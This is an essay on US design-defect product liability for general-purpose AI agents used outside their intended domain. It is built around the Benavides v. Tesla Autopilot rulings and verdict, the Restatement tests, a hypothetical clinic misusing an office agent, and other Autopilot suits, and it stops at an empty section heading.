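# Design-Defect Liability for General-Purpose AI Agents Used Outside Their Intended Domain

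## The question, the legal tests and a running example

A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. In the United States, a person injured by such a defect can sue the manufacturer for damages, even if they bought nothing from it. Courts developed the rules in cases about trucks, forklifts and machine tools. It is much less clear how the rules apply to a general-purpose AI agent, which is an AI system that can use software tools to carry out many kinds of task. The rules are hardest to apply when a customer uses the agent for work that its developer said it was not for.

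The nearest precedent concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a set of driver-assistance features including Autosteer, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The owner's manual for the 2019 Model S restricted Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads" and told drivers not to use it on city streets, but the software imposed no such restriction. According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, drivers could also engage Autopilot on two-lane county roads. George McGee was driving on one in Key Largo in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, and in August 2025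 a jury found the company partly liable.

The gap between the uses a maker allows in writing and the uses its product will accept is wider for a general-purpose agent than for a Tesla. Tesla excluded certain roads in its manual. An agent's maker may exclude whole professions in its terms, but the agent will often still accept a task in one of those professions if a user asks.

### What an agent is and what sets its domain

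*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) distinguishes language models, which return text, from agents, which plan how to reach a goal and then carry out the plan using search engines, spreadsheets and other software, with little human supervision. Kolt calls the former "copilots" and the latter "autopilots". Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, worked by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. Kolt lists ordering groceries and booking restaurant tables and flights among its uses, but the same method could also be used on other web pages, such as a pharmacy's order form.

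Users also leave much unspecified. In one of Kolt's examples, a user instructs an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The user does not say which platforms are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents.

This breadth comes from how developers build these systems. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares a conventional program to a vending machine, which dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. A spam filter that learns from examples, by contrast, forms its own rules for emails that no programmer has seen. A vending machine can do little beyond what its maker intended, but the developer of a large trained model has no complete list of what it can do and has to specify separately what it is meant to do.

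That second list is the agent's intended domain: the tasks, users and settings that the developer says the system is for. Developers set it out in usage policies, documentation and marketing, which can conflict. A sales page can promise help with everything while the terms exclude medicine. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish generalist agents from specialist ones, which companies sell for the workflows of a single sector. A specialist agent's tools and connections help keep it in its domain, but a generalist may have little except the developer's wording to limit its use. Gabison and Xian add that providers cannot anticipate how users will deploy their AI, and so may not want to carry the liability.

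Automated driving has a stricter notion, the operational design domain (ODD): the conditions, such as road type, for which the maker designed a driving feature. The definition before the Florida court also included geography, time of day and the surrounding environment. The plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, said McGee's road was outside Autopilot's ODD, partly because it had cross traffic, cyclists, pedestrians and no centre divider. Software can detect most of these from a map or a camera, and Tesla's already treated different roads differently, limiting cruise control to 45 miles per hour off the highway. Tesla accepted the definition but called it incomplete, because at this level of driver assistance the driver decides when to switch the feature on. An AI developer would presumably say the same about its customers. But the developer has nothing like the map. Whether a task counts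 as office work or medicine depends on what the task means, and software has to infer that from the request.

### Three kinds of defect

American product liability is mostly state law. Judges rely on two summaries of it from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The first is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, and the second is sections 1 and 2 of the Restatement (Third), from 1998. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, prints both. In the Institute's view, its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* supersedes section 402A, but a Restatement binds a court only if that court adopts it, and a number of states have kept the older rule.

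The 1998 text sorts defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, like a car that leaves the factory with a cracked bolt. It has a design defect when the design itself is the problem. It has a warning defect when the seller did not give reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced the danger.

The type of defect alleged determines what the injured person has to prove. In Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma, a 2007 Texas case, the owner of a nearly new pickup hit two parked cars and said the rear axle had come loose beforehand. Ford said the collision had torn it loose. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had asked the jurors only whether some "condition" made the truck unreasonably dangerous. The jurors might have been faulting Ford's design,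 and in Texas a design claim requires proof of a safer alternative.

Customers of the same AI release get the same model, so a copy that produces something harmful has seldom departed from its specification. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, observes that most erroneous outputs stem from training rather than a faulty part, and that the law therefore usually treats them as design defects. Herbosch proposes classing inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect instead, as part of a broader argument that AI agents resemble ordinary products more than people think. That argument is more persuasive for the systems Herbosch has in view, which perform "specific, targeted tasks", than for an agent that will attempt nearly anything.

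Plaintiffs want the manufacturing label because it brings strict liability. Under negligence law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant was careless. Under Judge Learned Hand's standard formula, failing to take a precaution is careless when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. Section 402A makes the seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product liable even if it took "all possible care", and even to people it has no contract with.

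On its face that covers design as well. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, argue that in substance it never did. They say the drafters of section 402A were thinking of manufacturing defects, along with a few designs that simply fail. When ordinary design cases began reaching juries in larger numbers in the 1970s and 1980s, courts had to say what was wrong with a machine that worked exactly as planned. Their answer was some version of Hand's, that the maker could have built it more safely at acceptable cost. Twerski and Henderson drafted the 1998 Restatement, so they are defending their own rule. They admit that they kept the word "negligence" out of its main text because they did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability".

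Many judges have resisted requiring plaintiffs to prove a safer design (Clune, 2024). A Nebraska court, for example, refused to impose this requirement, reasoning that it would restore the burden strict liability was supposed to remove. The objection has some force for AI, because developers hold most of the evidence about what else they could have built.

### The elements and the two tests

Florida law, which governed the Tesla case, has typical elements. The plaintiff must prove that there was a product, that the defendant manufactured it, that it was defective or unreasonably dangerous, that the defect proximately caused the harm, and that there was an injury. Most of the argument concerns the third element, because whether a product is defective depends on what uses the maker should have foreseen and, in most states, on what safer designs were available. The plaintiff must show that the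 defect more likely than not caused the harm, and the Florida court required expert testimony on the defect. The court also repeated the standard rule that a manufacturer does not insure the public against every foreseeable accident and need not sell the safest design possible.

The plaintiff need not be the customer. Section 402A mentions only the "ultimate user or consumer", but courts have applied it more broadly. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reprints an American opinion that extended the section to bystanders whose injury is reasonably foreseeable. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders in this sense.

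There are two competing tests for whether a design is defective. Under the risk-utility test, from section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A reasonable alternative design is a safer one that was feasible when the maker sold the product, without unacceptable expense or loss of usefulness. Twerski and Henderson call this comparison between two versions of the same sort of product marginal. Under an aggregate test, a court would instead decide whether the whole category does more harm than good, and they say that American courts have never imposed liability on that basis. A plaintiff therefore has to specify what the particular agent's design should have included, and cannot succeed by arguing that general-purpose agents are a bad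 idea.

The consumer-expectations test comes from section 402A and its commentary. In Florida's wording, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Because this includes foreseeable use, a maker does not automatically escape liability when a customer ignores the manual. Other states word the test differently. Nevada's version, in an opinion that appears in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, measures expectations against the product's "nature and intended function", which, read literally, favors a developer with narrow terms of use more than Florida's wording does.

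This test has a reputation for favouring plaintiffs, and it often does. In that Nevada case, Ford Motor Co. v. Trejo, Ford argued that consumers have no expectations about the strength-to-weight ratio of a car roof. The court rejected the argument, saying that jurors could work out what to expect from expert testimony together with the product's instructions, warnings and advertising. Under that approach, an AI developer's sales page and usage policy would be evidence. But the test can also defeat a claim. Twerski and Henderson recount Halliday v. Sturm, Ruger & Co., a 2002 Maryland case in which a three-year-old shot himself with a pistol his father had put under a mattress, against the manufacturer's warnings. The plaintiff proposed many safer designs, but the court barred the suit because the gun had worked as an ordinary consumer would expect.

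Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) also lets a jury infer a defect without evidence of an alternative design when the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens because a product is defective. The drafters' example is a new aircraft whose wings fall off while it is flying within its intended performance parameters. Twerski and Henderson limit this inference to products that fail in their "manifestly intended function". Someone who has taken a product outside its intended domain will have trouble showing that it fits either description.

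### Which test applies where

Clune surveyed the fifty states and the District of Columbia and found very little agreement.

| Rule for design defects | Where | Must the plaintiff prove an alternative design? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer expectations only | 7 states, among them Kansas, Nevada and Oklahoma | No, but it is admissible |
| Consumer expectations in form | 6 states, among them Indiana, Virginia and Wyoming | Yes |
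| Risk-utility | 16 jurisdictions, among them Texas, Ohio and Michigan, plus North Carolina except for firearms | Yes |
| Plaintiff may use either test | Alaska, Hawaii, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Washington | Not under consumer expectations |
| Risk-utility if the facts are too complex for lay jurors, otherwise either | Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida | Not under consumer expectations |

The other twelve have their own variants. Some rules also change over time. Florida's supreme court rejected the risk-utility test in 2015, and an appeals court brought it back in 2020. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, still reports a split between the two tests and combinations of them.

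In practice the differences are probably smaller than they look in the table. Clune cites a survey of the states that use consumer expectations alone, where plaintiffs almost always offer evidence of an alternative design even though they don't have to. Jurors want to know what the maker should have done instead. In California and the states that follow it, a case about an AI agent also seems likely to fall under the risk-utility test. The California Supreme Court reserves the consumer test for failures that people can judge from everyday experience, such as a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight.

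The burden of proof may matter more than the name of the test. In Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. It reasoned that the technical evidence is "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". Hawaii shifts the burden in the same way. Tennessee lets plaintiffs choose between the tests but leaves the burden on them.

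### The clinic

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent for office work (email, calendars, forms and spreadsheets). The terms of use exclude clinical use. A small clinic subscribes and has the agent handle prescription refills. The agent sends a pharmacy an order for ten times the right dose. The pharmacy fills the order, and the drug injures the patient.

In AI policy, the clinic is called the deployer, meaning the business that puts the agent into use. The patient is a stranger to the developer, like the two people beside the parked Tahoe, and has never seen the terms. The patient can sue the clinic for negligence, and very likely would, but a claim against the developer is harder.

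The patient's claim would have to be about design. The clinic's copy of the agent matches every other customer's, so the patient can't claim a manufacturing defect unless a court adopts Herbosch's proposal. A warning claim would be hard to make because the terms told the clinic not to use the agent this way. The patient could still object that the agent took on the refills at all and sent the order without stopping. The patient's lawyer might propose an agent that declines prescription orders, or one that holds them until a person at the clinic approves.

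How strong the claim looks depends a good deal on how one describes the task. The developer will say that the clinic used an office tool to prescribe drugs. The patient will say that the agent was doing ordinary office work, copying a number from a record into a form, and got the number wrong. Both descriptions are accurate. Under the patient's description, the accident looks more like a malfunction within the intended domain, and the patient might invoke the section 3 shortcut. McGee's road was harder for the software to drive on than a highway. The refill form may be no harder for the agent than an invoice, and the main difference is that a wrong digit can do more damage.

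## Benavides v. Tesla: liability for letting Autopilot run on the wrong roads

The developer in the clinic example ruled out clinical work in its terms and then sold an agent that would do it anyway. Tesla did much the same with Autosteer, and in Benavides v. Tesla a jury had to decide whether that made the car defective. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida gave the fullest public reasoning in the case in her pretrial order of 26 June 2025. Tesla had asked her to bar the plaintiffs' experts from testifying and to end the case without a trial. In deciding whether to end the case, Bloom had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs. She was therefore deciding what a reasonable jury could find, and she did not rule that Autopilot was defective.

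### The drive

George McGee bought his Model S in early 2019, partly for a 100-mile commute from Boca Raton to the Florida Keys that he made two or three times a week. He used Autopilot for at least 84 percent of his driving time. Near the end, the route followed Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane rural road with several curves, unpaved shoulders and hardly any lighting. People often walked along it and stopped their cars beside it. The road ended at a T intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light.

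On the night of 25 April 2019, Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour on this road. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62. Pressing the pedal overrides that limit but doesn't switch Autopilot off, so the car kept steering itself. A little over a minute before the crash, the display showed a warning that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The two sides never agreed on whether pressing the pedal also disabled automatic emergency braking. After the warning, McGee dropped his phone and reached for it.

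The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert, which McGee would not have seen because he was looking at the floor. He later agreed that if he had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about eleven seconds at that speed.

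Autopilot monitored whether a driver was paying attention by measuring the turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. If it sensed too little, it gave visual and audible warnings, and after three of them it locked the driver out for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 of these lockouts, or "strikeouts", in three months. He got around them by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive, and had Autopilot running again in two and a half minutes on average. On the night of the crash, he had already struck out once and was one audible warning away from a second strikeout. Tesla recorded all of this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

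The driver had never looked at the manual, but he testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, that he was responsible for driving it, and that it would not stop for stop signs. Tesla relied on these admissions. The driver also called Autopilot a "copilot" and said he had expected it to stop for a parked car, and the plaintiffs relied on that testimony.

### No restriction to the intended roads

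The plaintiffs' theory most directly relevant to AI agents was that Tesla should have made Autosteer unavailable on roads like Card Sound Road. Their experts Alan Moore, an engineer, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, both took the intended domain from Tesla's own documents. Tesla had described Autosteer as meant for roads with a centre divider and clear lane markings, and as unlikely to work properly on hills, on sharp curves or near toll booths. Card Sound Road had no divider and had all three of these features. Cummings added that Tesla had labelled barriers for its vision system only on or near highways, so the system in effect could not detect them elsewhere.

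Bloom read Moore's report as finding a defect because Tesla had an easy way to limit drivers' misuse of the product and chose not to use it. The possibility of misuse alone would not have been enough. The car's GPS could already identify the class of road, its curvature and its speed limit, and the software used that information to cap the cruise control. Autosteer already had an "Unavailable" state. Tesla's own expert admitted that the company could have confined Autopilot to its operational design domain. Tesla could therefore have adopted the alternative design by applying an existing restriction to more roads, without new sensors or research.

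The plaintiffs also pointed to General Motors' Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system that ran only on controlled highways. GM enforced this limit by geofencing, which means the software let the feature run only in mapped locations. Cummings cited Ford's BlueCruise as well, though Tesla maintained that in 2019 GM was the only manufacturer with the capability. Tesla mainly argued that the comparison was unfair because Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel and Autopilot did not, so GM had more reason to be strict about where its system ran.

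That is a reasonable point about whether Tesla should have geofenced Autopilot, but it is much weaker evidence that Tesla couldn't have. Bloom let the jurors hear the comparison, holding that the difference affected how much weight it deserved, which was for them to decide. The plaintiffs could also cite the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, which in 2017 had recommended limiting such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

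The patient in the clinic case would want similar evidence. A rival's office agent that declined prescription orders would serve the same purpose as Super Cruise. It would be even better to prove that the developer's own software could already distinguish a prescription from an invoice and that the developer had chosen not to act on the difference. Without such evidence, the jury would have only an expert's word that a safer agent was possible.

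### Weak monitoring of the driver

The plaintiffs' complaint about monitoring did not depend on the type of road. They said Autopilot was bad at detecting when the driver had stopped paying attention. Among the experts, Cummings wanted a camera that monitored the driver's face, while Moore wanted each strikeout to lock the driver out of Autopilot for a week instead of the rest of the drive.

Tesla argued that Cummings's criticism of slow hands-off alerts was irrelevant to this crash, because the car had sensed McGee's hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds. The plaintiffs replied that the attention test was measuring the wrong thing, since McGee had passed it with a hand on the wheel and his head near the floor. Bloom agreed that this was "precisely the problem".

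Moore's proposal of a week's ban after every strikeout raised a harder question of proof. Tesla said such bans would have changed McGee's whole history with the car, so nobody could know whether one would have been running on 25 April. Bloom called this argument persuasive but would not exclude the opinion because of it. McGee had struck out earlier in the same drive, so a ban starting then would have covered the crash. If the threat of a ban had made him more careful on earlier drives, that would have helped too.

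Moore's evidence that bans change behaviour was thin. He had talked to a number of Tesla owners without recording who they were, and called the result an "empirical study". Bloom accepted Tesla's criticism of the label but let him testify because engineers may rely on experience. She also noted that Tesla had since introduced a seven-day suspension, which made it harder for the company to argue that suspensions don't work.

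For a developer, the strikeouts are probably the most uncomfortable part of the record. Tesla's own system had logged a driver misusing Autopilot about once per commute, so Tesla had evidence of the misuse and didn't need to predict it. A developer whose logs showed the same clinic sending prescription orders every week would have a similar problem.

### Hazards detected without an alert

The plaintiffs also argued that a car that had detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked vehicle should have warned its driver or braked. Jurors can easily grasp this argument, but it was the weakest of the three theories on engineering grounds because neither expert had a worked-out alternative. Cummings could not say how the system should have decided whether to warn or brake, and left that question to Tesla's engineers. Moore conceded that the angle of the parked car, the poor light and the speed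 probably explained why the car did not warn or brake.

Tesla said that its collision warning and emergency braking were designed to detect a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not the side of a parked one, and that no 2019 car could have done better. Its expert Ryan Harrington tested the second claim on a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from that model year. Judge Bloom excluded his first round of tests, in which the cars approached the rear of a dummy vehicle at 25 miles per hour in daylight, because the conditions were too unlike the crash. She admitted the night-time tests, in which the cars drove at about 60 miles per hour towards the sides of stationary vehicles, including a black 2010 Tahoe like the one McGee hit. None of the test cars had its driver-assistance features switched on. The fairness of the tests therefore depended on how much of Autopilot was still working after McGee pressed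 the accelerator, which she also left to the jury.

The theory survived because of the consumer-expectations test. Bloom read Florida law as not requiring a reasonable alternative design, so it was enough that an ordinary consumer might have expected the car to warn or brake. There was evidence for that expectation, because Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said in 2016 that the radar would brake for anything large or dense, and that it would probably work better with Autopilot on than off. In Texas or Ohio, where the plaintiff has to prove an alternative design, this part of the case would have been at serious risk of failing. The claim that Tesla should have restricted Autosteer to its intended roads could have gone forward under either rule.

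### Why the design claim went to a jury

Autopilot was a Level 2 system on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, meaning it steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Under SAE guidance at the time, drivers decided when to use which features. Tesla had followed that guidance, so it responded that the plaintiffs were really complaining that Autopilot "does not prevent drivers from being irresponsible", and that no manufacturer has to build a foolproof product. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes how far companies must go to make products foolproof as an old question in product liability.

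Bloom accepted the principle, but she didn't think it settled the case, for several reasons.

Under Florida law, complying with an industry standard is evidence that a product is not defective, but it isn't conclusive. The SAE guidance also helped Tesla less than the company suggested, because under that guidance only Level 5 systems, which can drive anywhere without a human, have no limits on their domain. And a car can be more dangerous in places it was not designed for even when the driver is legally responsible for it, especially if the driver doesn't fully understand the risk.

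Tesla's own software also complicated its defense. Autopilot would not run with a seatbelt unfastened, a door open, the headlights off or the car above 90 miles per hour, so Tesla had already decided that some choices should not be left to the driver. This argument applies almost unchanged to AI. A developer whose agent refuses certain tasks can't easily say that the choice of task belongs entirely to the customer. The developer can say that it reserved refusals for the worst cases, and a jury might accept that, but it would then be defending which tasks it chose to refuse.

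The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could easily have made the car far less deadly, and said they were not demanding "a perfect car". Bloom held that McGee's admitted negligence did not rule out Autopilot as a second substantial cause. Because the plaintiffs had admissible expert evidence on both defect and cause, the design claim had to go to trial.

But the judge excluded Moore's opinion that Tesla should have trained its customers better, because he never said what the training should have contained. She also excluded his criticism of Tesla for selling "beta" software, because he hadn't explained what the word meant at Tesla or why it implied more danger. Calling an AI agent a "beta" or a "preview" presumably wouldn't prove by itself that the agent is more dangerous, either.

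She dismissed two claims in full. The first alleged a manufacturing defect, but the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's copy of the software differed from anyone else's. They argued that the claim should survive because mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects and experts had not yet settled the matter. She called the argument "specious". Her ruling is a bad sign for Herbosch's proposal to treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, although a plaintiff with evidence about the data would be better placed than these two were. The second claim, for negligent misrepresentation, failed because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and two people standing beside a parked car had not relied on anything Tesla said. The clinic's patient would face the same obstacle with the developer's sales page.

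### Instructions and warnings

The failure-to-warn claim also went to the jury, even though Tesla had issued many cautions. When a driver first enabled Autosteer, the car displayed a warning to do so only if they were willing to pay close attention and be ready to override it. On each later use, it displayed a message to keep their hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over.

Bloom declined to treat these messages as adequate warnings because they were closer to instructions, which tell the user what to do. Under the Florida appeals decisions she followed, a warning also has to convey what may happen if the user doesn't comply, such as serious injury or death. "Keep your hands on the wheel" doesn't convey that risk.

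The manual did mention death repeatedly, and Bloom thought its wording appeared accurate and clear. McGee hadn't read it, and in Florida a customer who never reads a warning usually can't claim that its contents were inadequate, unless the manufacturer is responsible for the failure to read it. This manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings said it was hard to access. Bloom therefore left the jury to decide whether Tesla had put its warnings where a driver would find them.

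Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn, because everyone knows that driving without looking is dangerous. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she doubted that this was obvious to people, given the product's name and what the company had said about it. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

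By the same reasoning, a line in an agent's window asking the user to review its work before sending would be an instruction. The exclusion of clinical use, deep in the terms of service, resembles McGee's manual. The analogy is imperfect because a business customer agrees to the terms when it subscribes, while McGee could drive for months without opening his manual.

### The verdict

At trial in the summer of 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and so led McGee to take his eyes off the road, according to Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025). In August the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds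 $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had already settled with both plaintiffs. The verdict was the first by a federal jury over a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). After losing, it asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Its lawyers argued that the verdict defied Florida tort law and common sense, and that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury. In a ruling released on 20 February 2026, Bloom refused, finding that the evidence at trial "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

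In October 2025, the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that an independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The plaintiffs relied heavily on the car's logs to show both the strikeouts and what the car had detected. Someone injured by an AI agent would depend on the developer's or deployer's records in the same way, but would have no physical wreckage to examine if those records went missing.

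### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked for judgment in Tesla's favour or a new trial. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) announced a brief addressing only the punitive damages award.

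*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) makes the broadest attack on the design theories. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed it jointly with other business groups, including the American Tort Reform Association, NetChoice, which represents online businesses, and a national association of insurers.

The groups argue that geofencing, camera monitoring and braking for hazards outside the lane were not customary in 2019, so no ordinary consumer would have expected them. They cite a Florida statute that requires a jury to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. In the trial court, the plaintiffs had answered this point by citing Super Cruise, which was on the road before the crash. The statute may not help Tesla much on geofencing, because the words the groups quote refer to "scientific and technical knowledge", and Tesla's own expert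 had agreed that the company knew how to geofence.

The groups also say the missing features would have had drawbacks. Their example is automatic braking, which can stop a car for a hazard that isn't there and cause a rear-end collision. That is a serious objection to the theory about undetected or ignored hazards. They offer no comparable example for geofencing. The obvious one would be that Autopilot makes some drivers safer on rural roads too, so switching it off there would lead to more deaths, but that argument needs crash data.

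On misuse, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its partners describe a manufacturer's duty as making a reasonably safe product that meets the expectations of ordinary consumers using it "as intended". The Florida test also covers use in a reasonably foreseeable manner, which they quote in full a few pages earlier, and the whole dispute is about that part. The plaintiffs argued before Bloom that manufacturers have to guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that drivers should be expected to grow complacent when a system does most of the driving. The groups also write that McGee "overrode every safety feature" of the car, but before trial Tesla had not disputed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree as he approached the intersection.

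Their argument about incentives is better. The plaintiffs wanted geofencing and a camera pointed at the driver in this car only because it had Autopilot, so Tesla could have reduced its exposure to liability by leaving out driver assistance, even if that feature saves lives. The plaintiffs can reply that a feature that encourages drivers to stop paying attention adds a danger that the maker should deal with. Which side is right depends largely on whether Autopilot, as people actually use it, prevents more crashes than it causes. The pretrial order did not settle that question.

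The groups also worry about hindsight, particularly in industries that change fast. Their example is the three-point seat belt, invented in 1959 and required in all new American cars by 1968. By the time a case reaches a jury, a safety feature that was once new looks like an ordinary precaution. Benavides took more than six years from crash to verdict. In that time, an AI agent's safeguards would go through many generations, and jurors would find it hard to remember what was feasible when the developer released the agent.

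U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a page that tracks the case, listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

### What the rulings bind

The judgment binds Tesla and the two plaintiffs unless the appeals court changes it. It doesn't require any other jury to find Autopilot defective, let alone an AI agent. Juries don't give reasons, so we can't tell from the award alone whether the jurors relied on the missing road restriction, the weak monitoring or the car's failure to brake, though the business groups write as if they accepted all three design theories. This matters for AI because only the first theory imposes liability for letting a product run outside its intended domain.

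Bloom's orders are those of one trial judge, so no other judge has to follow them, not even one in the same courthouse. Lawyers will still cite them as persuasive, since few judges have looked so closely at the gap between the limits in a manual and what the software enforces. She held only that a jury may find a defect where a manufacturer could have enforced its own stated limits but failed to, and she did not require manufacturers to enforce them.

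A published decision by the Eleventh Circuit would carry more weight, as it would bind the federal trial courts of Florida, Georgia and Alabama when they apply Florida law. It would not bind Florida's own judges, because the Florida Supreme Court is the final authority on the state's law. Federal judges must follow the state's appeals courts unless persuasive evidence suggests that its supreme court would disagree. The business groups therefore emphasize Tesla v. Banner, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to let a plaintiff seek punitive damages over Autopilot. Bloom had declined to apply it because the plaintiffs before her had a fuller record.

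Florida's legislature could also change the rules. A bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but Electrek notes that its sponsor can file it again.

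## Other Autopilot trials, recalls and marketing rulings

Tesla won both Autopilot cases known to have reached a jury before Benavides. Since losing Benavides, it has settled several others, some just before trial. Regulators have also faulted Autopilot's controls and name, though they apply different rules from those in an injury suit.

| Case | Road | Who was hurt | What the plaintiffs alleged | Outcome |
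| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hsu | City street, California | Driver | Defective design of Autopilot and the airbag | Verdict for Tesla, April 2023 |
| Molander | Freeway, California | Driver (killed) and two passengers | Manufacturing defect that made the car swerve | Verdict for Tesla, October 2023 |
| Huang | Divided highway, California | Driver (killed) | Exaggerated claims about Autopilot | Settled, April 2024 |
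| Banner | Divided highway with cross traffic, Florida | Driver (killed) | No effective way of avoiding collisions | Settled, July 2025 |
| Benavides | Two-lane rural road, Florida | Two bystanders, one killed | No road restriction, weak monitoring, no alert | Verdict against Tesla, August 2025; on appeal |
| Maldonado | Interstate, California | Passenger in another vehicle (killed) | Defective Autopilot technology | Settled, September 2025 |
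| Tran | Interstate, Texas | Driver | Failure to detect emergency vehicles or warn of that weakness | Settled, November 2025 |
| Mendoza | Interstate, California | Driver (killed) and a passenger | Product defect and misrepresentation | Settled, September 2026 |

### Two verdicts for Tesla

In 2019 Justine Hsu was using Autopilot in her Tesla Model S in stop-and-go traffic on a city street in Arcadia, California, when the car swerved into a concrete median at 20 to 30 miles per hour. The airbag broke her jaw and knocked out several teeth. She sought more than $3 million from Tesla. The company replied in a court filing that she had used Autopilot on city streets despite the manual's warning not to, according to Reuters' *US jury set to decide test case in Tesla Autopilot crash*. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury awarded her nothing. It found that neither Autopilot nor the airbag had failed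 to perform safely, and that Tesla had not intentionally failed to disclose facts.

Roy, Levine and Jin report in *Exclusive-Tesla's Autopilot never claimed to be self-pilot* (2023) that some jurors blamed Hsu's distraction when they explained the verdict afterwards. These jurors thought Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself. The foreperson cited the car's visual and audible warnings and said, "It's your vehicle." Hsu's lawyer objected that the warning to put her hands on the wheel had come less than a second before the impact.

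The jurors' published remarks concern attention rather than the type of road. Marquette Law School's *Tesla Wins First Trial Involving "Autopilot," but More Serious Cases Loom* (2023) says the suit sought to hold Tesla liable for a malfunction and for misleading marketing. On that account, Hsu's main complaint was that the car had steered badly, and Tesla brought up the intended domain to blame her. Two years later, the Benavides plaintiffs used the same limit in the manual to argue that the design was at fault.

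The second trial, Molander v. Tesla, concerned an alleged manufacturing defect more than use outside the intended domain. In 2019, Micah Lee's Model 3 left a Southern California freeway, hit a tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his passengers, Lindsay Molander and her eight-year-old son, were seriously injured. They sought $400 million. *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault in first lawsuit* (Nayak, 2023) reports that their lawyer told the jury the defect had caused Autopilot to send an excessive steering command. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on.

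The jury found no manufacturing defect by nine votes to three, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*. A civil verdict in California requires at least nine votes, so Tesla would not have won the verdict with one fewer.

The label "manufacturing defect" probably didn't help the plaintiffs. Their lawyer relied on a 2017 Tesla safety analysis, which he said identified a defect that caused Tesla vehicles to move unexpectedly into other lanes or off the road. A fault common to Tesla's cars would normally be a design defect.

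### Huang and Banner

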